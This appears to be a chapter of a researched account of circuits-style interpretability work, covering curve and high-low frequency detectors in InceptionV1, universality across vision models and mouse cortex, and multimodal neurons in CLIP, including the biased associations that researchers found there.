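The curve detectors develop from edges over five layers. Gabor filters near the input feed "proto-lines", which feed line detectors and early curve detectors in the following layers. The full curve detectors, in mixed3b, combine these lines and early curves. At each step, an earlier detector has a positive weight to a later one wherever its short line or curve would lie along the larger shape and match the shape's direction at that point.

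In the last step, an early curve detector in mixed3a connects to a mixed3b neuron through a 5×5 grid of weights. Olah and colleagues found that when the two have the same orientation, the positive weights in this grid form a curve, with small negative or zero weights around it. The mixed3b neuron is therefore excited when the early detector fires at points along the curve, and little or not at all when it fires elsewhere. If the two orientations differ slightly, the positive weights are often stronger towards the end of the curve where the orientations agree better.

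Early detectors for curves facing the opposite way have negative weights along the same path. The need for these is clear from a simple case. Near its midpoint, a shallow curve that bends upwards has roughly the equation

$$y=\frac{x^2}{2r}$$

and its opposite has $y=-x^2/2r$. At $x=0$ both are horizontal, so a neuron that only added up evidence for horizontal lines near the centre would respond to both. Inhibition from the opposite curves separates them. It would also explain why the echoes present in mixed3a have disappeared one layer later.

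These steps fit in one formula. Let $e_\varphi$ be the early curve detector with orientation $\varphi$, and let $h_\theta$ be the mixed3b neuron with orientation $\theta$. Leaving out the line detectors and all smaller inputs,

$$h_\theta(x)\approx \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(b+\sum_\varphi\sum_u w\big(\varphi-\theta,\;R_{-\theta}u\big)\,e_\varphi(x+u)\Big)$$

Here $u$ is the offset in the 5×5 grid, and $R_{-\theta}$ rotates it back by the angle $\theta$. For offsets along the curve, the weight $w$ is positive when $\varphi-\theta$ is near zero and negative when it is near 180 degrees. All the neurons share the same function $w$, and the weights depend only on how the two detectors are oriented relative to each other, so working out one curve detector gives the pattern for the other nine.

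*Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022), by a different group of researchers, describes removing weights from a network while preserving a chosen unit's response to particular inputs. For one unit that responds to parts of circles, the responses to arcs at different rotations depended on separate sets of weights, while the responses to arcs of different sizes at the same rotation shared theirs. This fits the tuning results for InceptionV1, where a curve detector is selective for orientation but responds to a wide range of radii.

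### Rotated copies

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, studied this symmetry across the network. In mathematics, a function $f$ is equivariant under a transformation $g$ if

$$f(g\cdot x)=g\cdot f(x)$$

which means that transforming the input has the same effect as transforming the output. For the curve detectors, $f$ takes an image and returns the ten activations at one position. Let $g$ be a tenth of a full turn. On the left-hand side, $g$ rotates the image around that position. On the right, it moves each activation one place along the list, since the curve that excited one detector now excites its neighbour.

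A convolutional network has one such symmetry by design, since shifting the image shifts the activations. InceptionV1's designers imposed this symmetry but did not impose the one for rotation, which appeared during training. The corresponding rule for weights is

$$W_{a\to b}=W_{T(a)\to T(b)}$$

where $T$ replaces each neuron with its transformed copy. If one early curve detector excites a later one along a certain path, then the early detector turned by 90 degrees should excite the later one turned by 90 degrees, along a path that has turned as well. Olah and colleagues showed this for four curve detectors spaced 90 degrees apart. They had selected the four because their weights were clean and their spacing was even, so the example shows the pattern at its best. A square grid of weights can also turn onto itself exactly only in steps of 90 degrees. At other angles the copies could match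 only approximately.

Symmetry can greatly reduce the work of understanding the weights. Ten early detectors and ten later ones have 100 connections between them, each a grid of weights. If the symmetry holds, only the angle between the two detectors matters, which leaves ten patterns to understand. Symmetries in the earlier layers reduce the work further. In his review of the series, Rohin Shah estimated the total reduction for the curve detectors at about fifty-fold. Olah and colleagues compared this to reverse-engineering a program in which the same function appears many times but only has to be understood once.

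Rotation is the most common symmetry in early vision, but there are others. Circle detectors recur at many sizes, usually with the larger ones in later layers, and colour detectors recur in different hues. If a detector responds to a contrast between two opposite colours, swapping the colours has the same effect as rotating the detector by 180 degrees. In the middle layers, rotated copies become less common and mirrored pairs become more common, such as the left-facing and right-facing dog heads. This makes sense, since photographs show dogs facing either way but rarely upside down.

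Circuits can also remove a symmetry. Some neurons detect circles, which look the same at every rotation, by taking input from curve detectors in every orientation, each at the place where its curve would form part of the circle. The network does this with small curves and circles in early layers and larger ones in later layers. Other neurons respond when the curves face away from the centre. The same templates therefore help explain several families of neurons besides the curve detectors.

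As a test, Olah and colleagues trained a new network, loosely modelled on InceptionV1, in which half the neurons had to come in 16 rotated copies and the other half had to respond the same way regardless of rotation. They did not try to tune it, and its accuracy was very poor. But it learned its own versions of the curve, boundary and parted-fur detectors, among others. Olah and colleagues counted this as a successful prediction, which slightly overstates it, because they had presented it as an open question whether such a network would learn familiar features or something entirely different. Still, the result makes it less likely that they had only imagined the families in InceptionV1.

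The symmetry is also easy to overuse. Finding a family can take a lot of work, some families lack a member, and one neuron may have slightly different connections from the rest. Olah and colleagues warned that treating such a neuron as an exact copy could leave gaps in the explanation. A researcher who relies more on the fifty-fold saving checks fewer neurons individually and is less likely to notice an exception.

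### The network written by hand

Someone who understands how a program works should be able to write it again. Programmers call this a clean-room reimplementation when they work from a description of what the program does, without copying its code. Olah wrote one for the curve detectors, and Cammarata later expanded it. The team called the result an "artificial artificial neural network".

The hand-built network contains hundreds of neurons over five layers, from edge detectors up to curve detectors. It was not trained. A small Python program filled in the weights, as Olah explained in his CVPR talk. The author chose them without looking at InceptionV1's weights, following only the rules the team had worked out, such as excitation along the tangent and rotated copies of each shape. The network has about 50,000 parameters, around a hundredth as many as InceptionV1.

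*Curve Circuits* compares the hand-written neurons with the learned ones by giving both the same synthetic curves. Cammarata and colleagues found that the hand-written neurons' responses approximate those of the learned neurons over a range of radii and orientations. Shah considered this powerful evidence that at least the person who wrote the network understood curve detectors. That seems right, because a network with a missing step will usually give wrong answers, while a diagram of a circuit can leave out a necessary step without anyone noticing.

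The hand-written network captures the central idea by recognizing curves mainly by their geometry, but it lacks the learned detectors' robustness to colour and texture, which is much of what makes them useful on photographs. The learned detectors respond to a curve whether it is the rim of a clock or the edge of a furry animal. The team's study of equivariance suggests that some of the difference comes from colour and texture cues that InceptionV1 combines with its shape detectors in several layers. Its line detectors, for instance, also take input from colour-contrast detectors. A change of colour across the line excites them whatever the two colours are, and a change of colour along the line inhibits them.

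Writing a curve detector that works doesn't show that InceptionV1 uses the same method, because two programs can give the same answers by different steps. The evidence for a shared method has to come from the weights, where excitation along the tangent and inhibition from opposite curves are plainly visible. Together, the working detector and the weights make a strong case that the team had found the main algorithm, but they don't show that it had found everything the ten neurons do.

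### What the study left open

Even for the curve detectors, Olah and colleagues admitted that they did not understand the role of many of the weaker connections. They saw no sign of a second function among these connections, but one could still be there, as it could in the unexplained 45% of the output of 3b:379.

The detectors are also surprisingly fragile. The heat maps for drawn curves contain thin wisps where a change in orientation or curvature that a person would barely notice changes the activation by several standard deviations. The team saw the same problem as early as the edge detectors in conv2d1. The team had varied only two properties of a simple drawing, and an image has many thousands of pixels that can vary independently, so it expected much worse cases to exist. The claim of generality holds for most curves, but small exceptions are scattered throughout the range, and neither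 the tangent rule nor the hand-written network accounts for them.

The curve neurons also show "combing", a preference for small lines at right angles to the curve, like the teeth of a comb. It is easy to see in the feature visualizations. When the team built a prototype that used the curve neurons to trace the outlines in photographs, combing made unwanted lines branch off the tracings. Line detectors show combing too, and it occurs in other networks, including ones trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet. There is also weak evidence for it in animals. In one experiment, a circle with lines protruding outwards was among the images that most excited a neuron in a macaque's visual cortex.

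The team considered several explanations for combing. Many curves in the modern world have lines across them, such as the spokes of a wheel or the marks on the rim of a clock. Combing may also help the curve neurons contribute to detecting fur, or the lines may increase the contrast in orientation between the curve and its surroundings.

The most interesting explanation is that combing is a by-product of how the weights produce something else, with no use of its own. A curve detector has to distinguish a single strong line from a texture of many parallel lines, so parallel lines beside the curve should inhibit it. In conv2d1, edge detectors are already inhibited by lines at right angles to their own. If a curve detector takes positive input from edge detectors for lines that cross the curve, lines parallel to the curve will silence those edge detectors and so remove some of its excitation.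 This inhibits the curve detector without extra neurons, and it limits the inhibition, because an edge detector's activation can't fall below zero. As a side effect, lines across the curve excite the curve detector. The team had no clear favourite among these explanations, so even in the circuit it knew best, it could not tell whether a visible and widespread property was useful to the network or an accident.

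The radial tuning curve for mixed3b also has gaps, two large ones at the top and smaller ones at the bottom, where none of the family's ten neurons responds well. The team thought that double-curve neurons, each of which responds to curves in two quite different orientations, help to fill these gaps. The claim that the layer covers every orientation then depends on neurons that the team had left out of the family and that look polysemantic. In 2024 Gorton found further curve detectors spread over combinations of neurons, and some of these detectors respond to orientations in the gaps. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) argue that all the curve neurons read from one continuous curved surface in the layer's activity, in which case the ten orientations would be ten readings of a single feature.

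## January 2021: high-low frequency detectors and the case for universality

Nobody was surprised to find curve detectors, which made them a weaker test of the team's method. Neuroscientists had already reported similar cells in animals, and it is easy to guess how a network could build a curve from edges and what it would use one for. People may only be able to understand the parts of a network that they could have thought of themselves. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (Schubert, Voss et al., 2021) addresses this worry by describing 15 neurons in mixed3a that the team had not expected.

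Each of these neurons responds to fine texture on one side of its receptive field and a smooth or blurry area on the other. The name comes from spatial frequency, which is high where brightness rises and falls many times over a short distance. The team came across the neurons while surveying early vision. Olah and colleagues admitted that the detectors had confused them at first but seemed "simple and elegant" in retrospect.

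The example shows that the method can explain a feature nobody predicted, but not how often it does so, because the team wrote up a family of neurons it had already explained. The same survey left many neurons in the next layer without a short description.

### What the fifteen neurons respond to

The team started with feature visualization, optimizing a varied set of images to activate neuron 136. All of them showed a contrast between fine detail and smooth areas, just as all the images for the curve neurons had shown curves.

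In photographs, these neurons usually fire where an object in sharp focus, such as the latticework of a microphone or the tiny head feathers of a hummingbird, appears against a blurred background. But neuron 136 also fires for the brushed metal of a music player next to its shiny screen, and for the text of a watermark. Texture can change where no object ends, so the team did not count these neurons as boundary detectors.

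The team then drew test images whose two halves differed in spatial frequency. It rotated the images, varied the ratio between the two frequencies, and plotted each neuron's response to every combination. Each neuron preferred a limited range of orientations, and the family covered all 360 degrees. The family has to cover the full circle because rotating an image by 180 degrees swaps its fine and smooth sides, which produces a different stimulus.

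The team had less evidence for high-low frequency detectors than for curve detectors. Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020 that all seven of their arguments about curves would work for these neurons with some tweaking. But the 2021 article has no hand-written version of the circuit, and nothing comparable to the 800 crops that Cammarata labelled for one curve neuron. It shows clearly what makes these neurons fire most strongly, but includes little about what makes them fire weakly.

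### Two textures with opposite signs

A network could build such a detector in at least two ways. It could combine earlier neurons that respond to a texture contrast in a particular direction, much as the curve detectors combine smaller curves. Or it could combine neurons that respond to a texture in any orientation, and get the direction entirely from their spatial arrangement.

The weights are more consistent with the second method. For example, most of the strong weights from conv2d2 to detector 110 either excite it on the left and inhibit it on the right, or do the opposite. Every detector in the family is connected to the same two groups of conv2d2 neurons, in different spatial arrangements. One group responds to fine textures in general, and the other to coarse ones.

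To check that the groups were real, the team used non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates a large table of numbers by the product of two smaller ones. Let $w_{ij}(u)$ be the weight from conv2d2 neuron $i$ to detector $j$ at offset $u$. With a high-frequency factor $H$ and a low-frequency factor $L$, the approximation is

$$w_{ij}(u)\approx a_i^{H}\,s_j^{H}(u)+a_i^{L}\,s_j^{L}(u),\qquad a_i^{H},\,a_i^{L}\ge 0$$

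The coefficient $a_i$ measures how much neuron $i$ contributes to a factor, and $s_j(u)$ is a small map of where detector $j$ takes input from that factor. The team required only the coefficients to be non-negative, because the maps have to represent inhibition as well as excitation. It did the same for the weights from conv2d1, one layer further back, and listed five neurons for each factor:

| Layer | Factor | Coefficients |
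|---|---|---|
| conv2d2 | high frequency | 0.93, 0.73, 0.66, 0.59, 0.55 |
| conv2d2 | low frequency | 0.44, 0.41, 0.38, 0.36, 0.34 |
| conv2d1 | high frequency | 0.86, 0.81, 0.64, 0.53, 0.52 |
| conv2d1 | low frequency | 0.49, 0.48, 0.45, 0.43, 0.42 |

No single neuron dominates any of the factors, and the coefficients for low frequency are almost equal. "Fine texture" and "coarse texture" are therefore directions in these layers, and someone who looked only for a single neuron representing each would miss them. (The larger numbers for high frequency need not mean anything. Doubling all the coefficients of a factor and halving its maps leaves the product unchanged.)

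The maps for the two factors are nearly mirror images in sign. Where high frequency excites a detector, low frequency inhibits it, and vice versa. If $H(x)$ and $L(x)$ are the weighted sums of neuron activations for each factor at position $x$, and $s_j$ is the map for high frequency, then roughly

$$h_j(x)\approx\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(b_j+\sum_u s_j(u)\,\big[H(x+u)-L(x+u)\big]\Big)$$

$s_j$ is positive on the side where the detector responds more strongly to fine texture and negative on the other side. If the two sides balance, a texture that fills the whole receptive field cancels out. The detector works like an edge detector that compares texture instead of brightness. The team noticed that the columns of weights resemble the 1-2-1 pattern of the Sobel filter, a standard hand-designed edge detector.

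A factorization into two parts always produces two factors, whatever they represent, so the team also checked what each one responded to. It made images with a single frequency throughout, varied the frequency and orientation, and computed each factor's response. Orientation had little effect on the responses. The high-frequency factor responded to fine patterns and the low-frequency factor to coarse ones, as their names imply.

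InceptionV1's design may have made this result look neater than it is. A bottleneck sits between conv2d2 and mixed3a, so the expanded weights are already a product of two smaller sets of weights, a structure very similar to the one the factorization is meant to find. For weights that span more than one layer, the team also removed the non-linear steps, and it acknowledged that this was "not a great approximation" of the network's behaviour.

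Schubert and colleagues also found exceptions that the factorization doesn't fully capture. For example, the weights from neuron 181 of conv2d2 to detector 70 in mixed3a look like those from an ordinary fine-texture neuron, perhaps with a slight positive bias. Neuron 181 already responds to a contrast between textures, so one would expect a solid positive stripe down the middle of the weights, which would let detector 70 use that contrast directly. The team guessed that neuron 181 responds more strongly to high frequencies despite its spatial structure. They did not report testing this, although the single-frequency images would have made the test easy.

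### What the next layer does with them

The team ranked the neurons of mixed3b by the overall size of their weights from the high-low frequency detectors. Of the top 20, eight help detect boundaries. Schubert and colleagues call boundary detection by far the primary use of the detectors, which is fair if no other single use comes close, but 12 of the 20 neurons are not part of it. The detectors also feed neurons for bumps, divots, lines, curves and textures.

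The weights also show how boundary detectors come to respond regardless of which side has the fine texture. Neuron 345, for instance, takes positive input along a vertical line from high-low frequency detectors facing either way. Neuron 314, which detects double boundaries, has negative weights where the object should continue without a break, so a texture change there inhibits it.

All of this evidence comes from reading the network's weights. The team did not report testing how much worse the boundary detectors perform without the 15 high-low frequency detectors, so it is unclear how much those 15 contribute.

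### Do other networks learn the same features?

So far the explanation covers 15 neurons in one classifier from 2014. Its value depends partly on universality, the hypothesis that other networks learn the same features and circuits. Olah and colleagues expected circuits research to become a different kind of work if universality were false, but not to fail. They compared this to biology in a world where every species had its own organelles, and where studying cells in general might make little sense.

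If universality held in its strongest form, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" and use it on every new model. This would mostly save time on naming neurons. The team described 1,056 neurons of early vision from scratch, but with a reliable catalogue, researchers could match the next network's neurons to known families and focus on those that didn't fit. If universality were mostly false, they would have to choose a few important models and, as Olah and colleagues put it, "hope they stop changing every year".

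"Zoom In" (2020) reported that curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors appeared in several other networks, including some trained on photographs of places, but it called this evidence anecdotal. It set a demanding standard for stronger evidence, which would require characterizing several features, showing that these exact features form in many models, and then showing that the same pattern of weights connects them. Correlation is not enough to show that two features are the same, because highly correlated neurons in different networks can still detect different things, such as fur texture and a dog's body.

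The 2021 article comes closer to this standard for one family. Schubert and colleagues found high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet (the 2012 ImageNet winner), InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50. In these networks and InceptionV1, the detectors are between 29% and 33% of the way through the layers. They are individual neurons, not combinations chosen to imitate the originals, and each network's family covers the full circle of orientations. A version of AlexNet trained on images of places has at least three candidate detectors.

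The team also factorized the weights into these detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50. Each time, it found one high-frequency and one low-frequency factor with nearly opposite maps. This is evidence that the networks share a circuit as well as a feature. It also largely answers the worry about the bottleneck, since the factors appear in networks without it. But all of these networks are convolutional and classify photographs, and the detectors lie in the first third of each. The team did not report how many networks it had searched without success.

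### Matching neurons automatically

Later researchers replaced the search by eye with correlation. Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues (2023), in *Rosetta Neurons*, compared eight vision models, three of which generate images. They had a generative model make images, fed these to a second model, scaled the activation maps of both to the same size, and computed for neurons $j$ and $k$

$$r_{jk}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_t\frac{\big(h_j(t)-\mu_j\big)\big(g_k(t)-\mu_k\big)}{\sigma_j\,\sigma_k}$$

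where $t$ runs over every position in every image, $h_j$ and $g_k$ are the two activations, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are their means and standard deviations. They kept a pair only if each neuron was among the other's five best matches.

The method typically found around 50 shared concepts per dataset, which is few for networks with thousands of channels. Some were contours and colours, but others were parts of objects, so the overlap is not confined to low-level features. The method also runs into the problem that Olah and colleagues had described. In one generated picture of a dog, the matched "tongue" neurons in two models fired where the tongue would normally be, although no tongue was visible. Both neurons may have been responding to the context around a tongue.

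Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, applied the matching to much larger models, all of them transformers. They kept only pairs that were each other's single best match, and found that the number of shared neurons $R$ grows with the total number of neurons $x$ as

$$R=c\,x^{\alpha},\qquad \alpha\approx 0.5\text{ to }0.7$$

A network with ten times as many neurons then has only three to five times as many shared ones, so they make up a smaller share of the total. The fit held for vision models of up to 5 billion parameters and language models of up to 30 billion. Untrained networks produced few matches, and neither they nor a comparison with shuffled inputs showed the same trend.

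Their explanation is that a network has more features than neurons, so only the most valuable features can have a neuron of their own. Suppose the feature of rank $r$ has value $r^{-\beta}$, with $\beta>1$, and the benefit of representing it more cleanly grows only logarithmically. In the best allocation for a network with $N$ neurons, the number of features with their own neuron is then proportional to $N^{1/\beta}$. The measured exponents correspond to a $\beta$ between about 1.4 and 2. The explanation also predicts that shared neurons become purer in larger models while the rest stay mixed. In one family of vision models, Dravid and colleagues had a language model judge the images that most excited each neuron, and its ratings followed this pattern. This check is fairly weak because it ignores moderate activations.

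This result is discouraging for the plan of studying every neuron, because the catalogue of shared neurons would get longer with every larger model but cover a smaller fraction of it. Larger networks may still have as much in common as smaller ones, though, since matching neurons one to one misses any feature that several neurons represent together.

*Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) looks for shared directions instead by training a single dictionary of features on several vision models. The shared concepts range from "yellow" to "dog face" and "bolts". The first 200 concepts fire together across the models 60% to 80% of the time, but another group fires mainly in some of the models. Because the method trains a common dictionary, it is better at finding shared concepts than at measuring how the models differ.

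*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison, covering 162 vision models at the layer just before the output. The study measured how similarly each model represented every pair of images in a set of 22,248 object photographs, then factorized each model's similarities into 50 non-negative dimensions. It scored each dimension by how closely it matched its counterparts in the other models, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 a perfect match. The scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54, while independent runs of the same model reached a median of 0.84.

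Human raters looked at the top photographs for 1,059 of the dimensions. They found no common theme for 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with only 4% of the most universal ones. Most of the highly universal dimensions grouped images by meaning, such as animals or food, which is good evidence that convergence extends well beyond edges and textures. However, the model-specific dimensions contributed about as much to each model's similarity structure as the universal ones. A catalogue of universal features would therefore cover the part people find easiest to interpret and omit much of the rest.

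Mahner and colleagues also could not explain the convergence by architecture, training data, training objective, size or accuracy. None of these automatic comparisons includes the weights between features, so they do not test whether higher-level circuits also recur.

### A similar division in the mouse

Some neuroscientists had suggested to the OpenAI team that high-low frequency detectors might exist in animals. Olah and colleagues wrote that finding a feature first in artificial networks and then in biology would be "extremely strong evidence" for universality. Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) reported something close to this in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*.

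They showed 5,100 photographs to awake mice, recorded thousands of neurons, and trained a convolutional network to predict each neuron's responses. They used this network to make 20 images per neuron that were as different from each other as possible while keeping the predicted response at or above 85% of the maximum. This is like feature visualization with a reward for diversity, except that the researchers could show the results to the same living neurons the next day. The images worked nearly as well as predicted, producing on average 75% of the response to the best single image.

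Many neurons needed a fixed pattern in one part of the receptive field but responded to almost any crop from a particular texture in the other. In 76.5% of neurons, the part where the crop could vary was tuned to higher spatial frequencies. Ding and colleagues also filled the outlines of birds and their backgrounds with striped patterns. They ran the resulting images through the predictive network but did not show them to the mice. For 99.1% of the model neurons, the most exciting crop contained a boundary, and for 39.2% the two sides differed in spatial frequency alone.

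Ding and colleagues say that this closely parallels the high-low frequency detectors. Their method did not presuppose any such feature, which strengthens the comparison, but the two projects were not entirely separate. The OpenAI team had thanked one of Ding's co-authors, Sophia Sanborn, in 2020 for discussing links with neuroscience. The match is also inexact. InceptionV1's low-frequency factor responds to coarse patterns in almost any orientation, but the fixed part of the mouse receptive field is much more specific. When the researchers replaced its contents with random patches of photographs, the response fell to 55%.

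Researchers still don't know whether the mouse builds these cells from separate fine and coarse inputs, as InceptionV1 does. Ding and colleagues examined 706 connected pairs of neurons in a map of mouse cortex and found that the receiving neuron tends to tolerate more variation than the one that feeds it, but they would need a more complete wiring diagram to see how several inputs together produce the two-part structure.

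## March 2021: multimodal neurons in CLIP

InceptionV1 and the networks the team had compared with it all learned to sort photographs into fixed categories. In January 2021 OpenAI announced CLIP, a model that learns from captions instead. Gabriel Goh, who worked on both projects, used the team's tools to study neurons near CLIP's output, the region that had been hardest to interpret in InceptionV1. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) describes neurons there that respond to the same concept whether it appears as a photograph, a drawing or a written word.

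### Training on captions

The 1,000 labels used to train an ImageNet classifier carry no information about how they relate, such as that a Labrador is more like a poodle than like a fireboat. CLIP learns from captions instead of a fixed list of labels. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million images with their accompanying text from the internet. They first trained a network to predict each caption word for word, but it learned slowly. Training it only to match captions to images was roughly twelve times as efficient.

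CLIP consists of two networks. One turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other turns a text into a list of the same length. These lists are called embeddings. Take a batch of $N$ images with their captions, and let $a_i$ and $b_i$ be the embeddings of image $i$ and its caption, scaled to length 1. The similarity of image $i$ and caption $j$ is $s_{ij}=a_i\cdot b_j/\tau$, where $\tau$ is a learned constant, and training minimizes

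$$\mathcal L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}}}\right]$$

The first fraction is the probability of picking the right caption for image $i$, and the second is the probability of picking the right image for caption $i$. Raising both probabilities pulls matching pairs together and pushes the others apart. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each training step is like classification with 32,768 categories and one example of each.

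To use CLIP as a classifier, one writes a sentence for each category, such as "A photo of a dog", and picks the sentence whose embedding is closest to that of the image. The text embeddings serve as the classifier's last layer of weights, and anyone can change them by writing different sentences. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled examples. The best CLIP model classified 76.2% of ImageNet photographs correctly this way, matching ResNet-50, a standard classifier trained on 1.28 million labelled photographs.

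Matching images to captions also draws on knowledge that ImageNet doesn't test. It is hard to match a photograph of a politician to its caption without recognizing the politician, and an image often contains words that help identify its caption. CLIP therefore learned to read, though unevenly. When Radford and colleagues rendered sentences as images, a simple classifier on CLIP's embeddings could tell positive sentences from negative ones with 80.5% accuracy. But on handwritten digits, zero-shot CLIP did worse than a linear classifier on the raw pixels.

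The study concentrated on RN50x4, a mid-sized model whose image encoder is a residual network with about four times the computation of ResNet-50. Residual networks had made one early commenter doubt the whole programme. Goh and colleagues found multimodal neurons in every CLIP model they examined, but feature visualization worked poorly on the largest ones, for reasons they could not explain.

They also looked at an earlier version trained to predict captions. Its features seemed similar, which suggests that the matching task isn't essential. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) describes multimodal units even in a language model that was trained only on text and received images through a single added linear layer. One of them fires for image regions that contain water and makes words such as "swim" and "fishes" more likely.

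### One neuron, many kinds of picture

Michael Petrov and Goh came across the first multimodal neuron while looking through dataset examples. It responds to people in Spider-Man costumes, comic-book drawings of him, spiders, and an image of the word "spider". OpenAI compared it to a cell that neuroscientists had reported in 2005 in a human patient, which fired for photographs of the actress Halle Berry, sketches of her, and her written name. Neuron 483 in InceptionV1, by contrast, responds to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings of faces or to text.

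Such a neuron is difficult for feature visualization, which tends to blend the different kinds of stimulus into nonsense or to show only one of them. Goh's solution was *faceted* feature visualization, which steers the image towards a chosen theme, such as faces, logos or text. The researcher collects images of the theme and trains a linear classifier, with weights $w$, to tell them from ordinary images using the activations of an earlier layer. Let $g(x)$ be those activations for image $x$, and let $f$ be the rest of the computation up to the neuron. Instead of maximizing the neuron's activation $f(g(x))$ alone, one maximizes

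$$f(g(x))+w^{T}\big(g(x)\odot\nabla f(g(x))\big)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The product $g(x)\odot\nabla f(g(x))$ estimates how much each earlier channel contributes to the neuron, by the same rule of activation times gradient that the team had used to explain single predictions. The second term is large when the channels that excite the neuron are also typical of the theme. Rewarding the theme directly, with $w^{T}g(x)$, gave much worse pictures. Goh and colleagues think this is because the gradient filters out whatever doesn't help the neuron fire.

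For a neuron that represents an emotion, the face version shows the matching expression, such as a smile or wide-eyed shock. These pictures are weaker evidence than the ones for curves. For the curve neurons, the team rewarded variety and still got only curves. Here the researcher asks for a face, so only the particular expression is evidence of what the neuron represents.

Because CLIP can read text in images, the team had another easy way to test its neurons. They drew English words as images and recorded which words activated each neuron most. They also searched in the opposite direction, changing a caption step by step to find the text that best matched a given neuron. For the "shocked" neuron, this produced strings such as "omg!". The published captions are a selection from a larger set.

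Goh and colleagues checked a sample of 50 neurons from CLIP's last convolutional layer and judged 76% interpretable, 18% polysemantic but with interpretable parts, and 6% uninterpretable. Because the sample was small, the true share of interpretable neurons could be from 64% to 88%. Even 64% would be surprising after InceptionV1, where feature visualizations for the last layer had been mostly nonsensical collages.

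Some of the difference may come from the standard for calling a neuron interpretable, though. A neuron for Christmas can respond to trees, beards and snow and still count as interpretable, because the person judging it knows what connects them. It is sometimes hard to tell a broad concept from a mixture of unrelated ones. One CLIP neuron responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, which look like three concepts joined by their spelling.

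### People, places and emotions

The team sorted the neurons into families by hand, as it had done for early vision. The families include neurons for holidays, brands, art styles, religions (their symbols, buildings and texts), fictional universes and the number of objects in an image. A few neurons respond mainly to spelling, such as the ending "-ing". Goh and colleagues studied the neurons for people, emotions and regions more closely.

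CLIP represents most of the people it recognizes with a combination of neurons rather than a dedicated one. Donald Trump was the only person with his own neuron in every CLIP model studied. Nick Cammarata studied that neuron by labelling about 650 images blind, as he had done for curves. At activations above 30 standard deviations, more than 90% of the images were related to Trump. Associates such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon appeared at lower activations, so the team described the neuron as a landscape of associations with Trump as its highest peak. As in the curve study, the labels can't show how many pictures of Trump the neuron misses.

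Images related to black and gay rights gave the neuron negative values before its ReLU. The sample had only four such images, so the team searched for 20 more, which reliably produced values about three to six standard deviations below zero. These values show an association in the weights, but the ReLU sets them to zero, so the association doesn't reach the neuron's output.

Region neurons respond to the names of countries and cities, to architecture, clothing, wildlife and faces, and to the matching part of an unlabelled world map. For 64 neurons in RN50x4, or 2.5% of the layer, the five strongest words were all geographical terms. Goh and colleagues estimate the true share of region neurons at about 4%, or up to 8% on a looser definition. Africa accounts for only around 4% of these neurons, though it has about a fifth of the world's land.

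For one of the three African neurons the team labelled more than 400 images. Flags and country names excite the neuron most. At medium strength, which is much more common, it responds mostly to people of African descent. Someone who looked only at the top images would describe the rarer part of its behaviour. (The team called this the East Africa neuron, but the word that excites it most is "Ghana", a country in West Africa. They admitted that they lacked the cultural knowledge to tell the three neurons apart properly.)

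CLIP has dozens of emotion neurons, which respond to facial expressions, body language and words. The surprise neuron fires for "OMG!" and for mostly covered faces. English has many more words for emotions than CLIP has emotion neurons, so the team asked how the model represents the other emotions.

### How the output uses the neurons

The answer comes from the weights between the last convolutional layer and the text. Let $x_{\text{img}}$ be the activations of the image neurons and $x_{\text{text}}$ the embedding of a text. If one ignores the positions of things in the image and simplifies the attention step that combines them, the score for a match is

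$$\text{score}\approx\frac{x_{\text{img}}^{T}\,W\,x_{\text{text}}}{\lVert x_{\text{img}}\rVert\,\lVert x_{\text{text}}\rVert}$$

For a fixed text, $Wx_{\text{text}}$ is a list with one weight for every image neuron. A neuron with a large positive weight counts as evidence for the text. Goh and colleagues called the approximation "somewhat extreme".

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* used a sparse classifier on sentences such as "I am feeling jealous" to pick out the few neurons that best distinguish each emotion from the others. Jealousy came out as success plus grumpy, boredom as relaxed plus grumpy, and surprise as celebration plus shock. Intimacy was a soft smile plus a heart, minus sickness. "Embarrassed" included a neuron for the years 2000 to 2012, which shows that these sums describe how people write captions rather than how emotions work.

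The researchers removed neurons that responded to bigrams (pairs of adjacent letters or words) from the lists by hand, so the published sums are tidier than what the method produced. They ran one causal check, raising the activation of the strongest neuron in each sum while the network processed a blank image, and confirmed that the score for the emotion word went up. This supports the approximation for those neurons, but it doesn't test whether a name such as "grumpy" is the right one.

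A second experiment examined which neurons support each ImageNet label. The team trained a linear classifier on CLIP's neurons, limiting it to about three per category. The correct label was among its top five guesses 56.4% of the time, which is poor for an ImageNet classifier but remarkable given so few neurons. The classifier had few enough weights that every one could be inspected. One neuron supports many kinds of bird, another supports guitars, violins and banjos, and an underwater neuron supports a set of categories that don't belong together zoologically.

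Goh and colleagues noticed that this grouping roughly follows the hierarchy behind ImageNet's categories, which CLIP had never been given, and suggested that such hierarchies may be universal in learning systems. This evidence is too weak to support that suggestion. A classifier with three neurons per category has to share general neurons between similar categories, and captions already use general words like "bird", so some hierarchy was likely to appear whatever the network's internal structure.

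Using the same methods, the team also found associations that it considered troubling. OpenAI listed a "Middle East" neuron associated with terrorism, an "immigration" neuron that responds to Latin America, and a neuron that fires for both dark-skinned people and gorillas. In the sums of neurons that represent emotions, "accepted" includes an LGBT neuron, "confident" includes one for overweight people, and "pressured" includes one for Asian culture.

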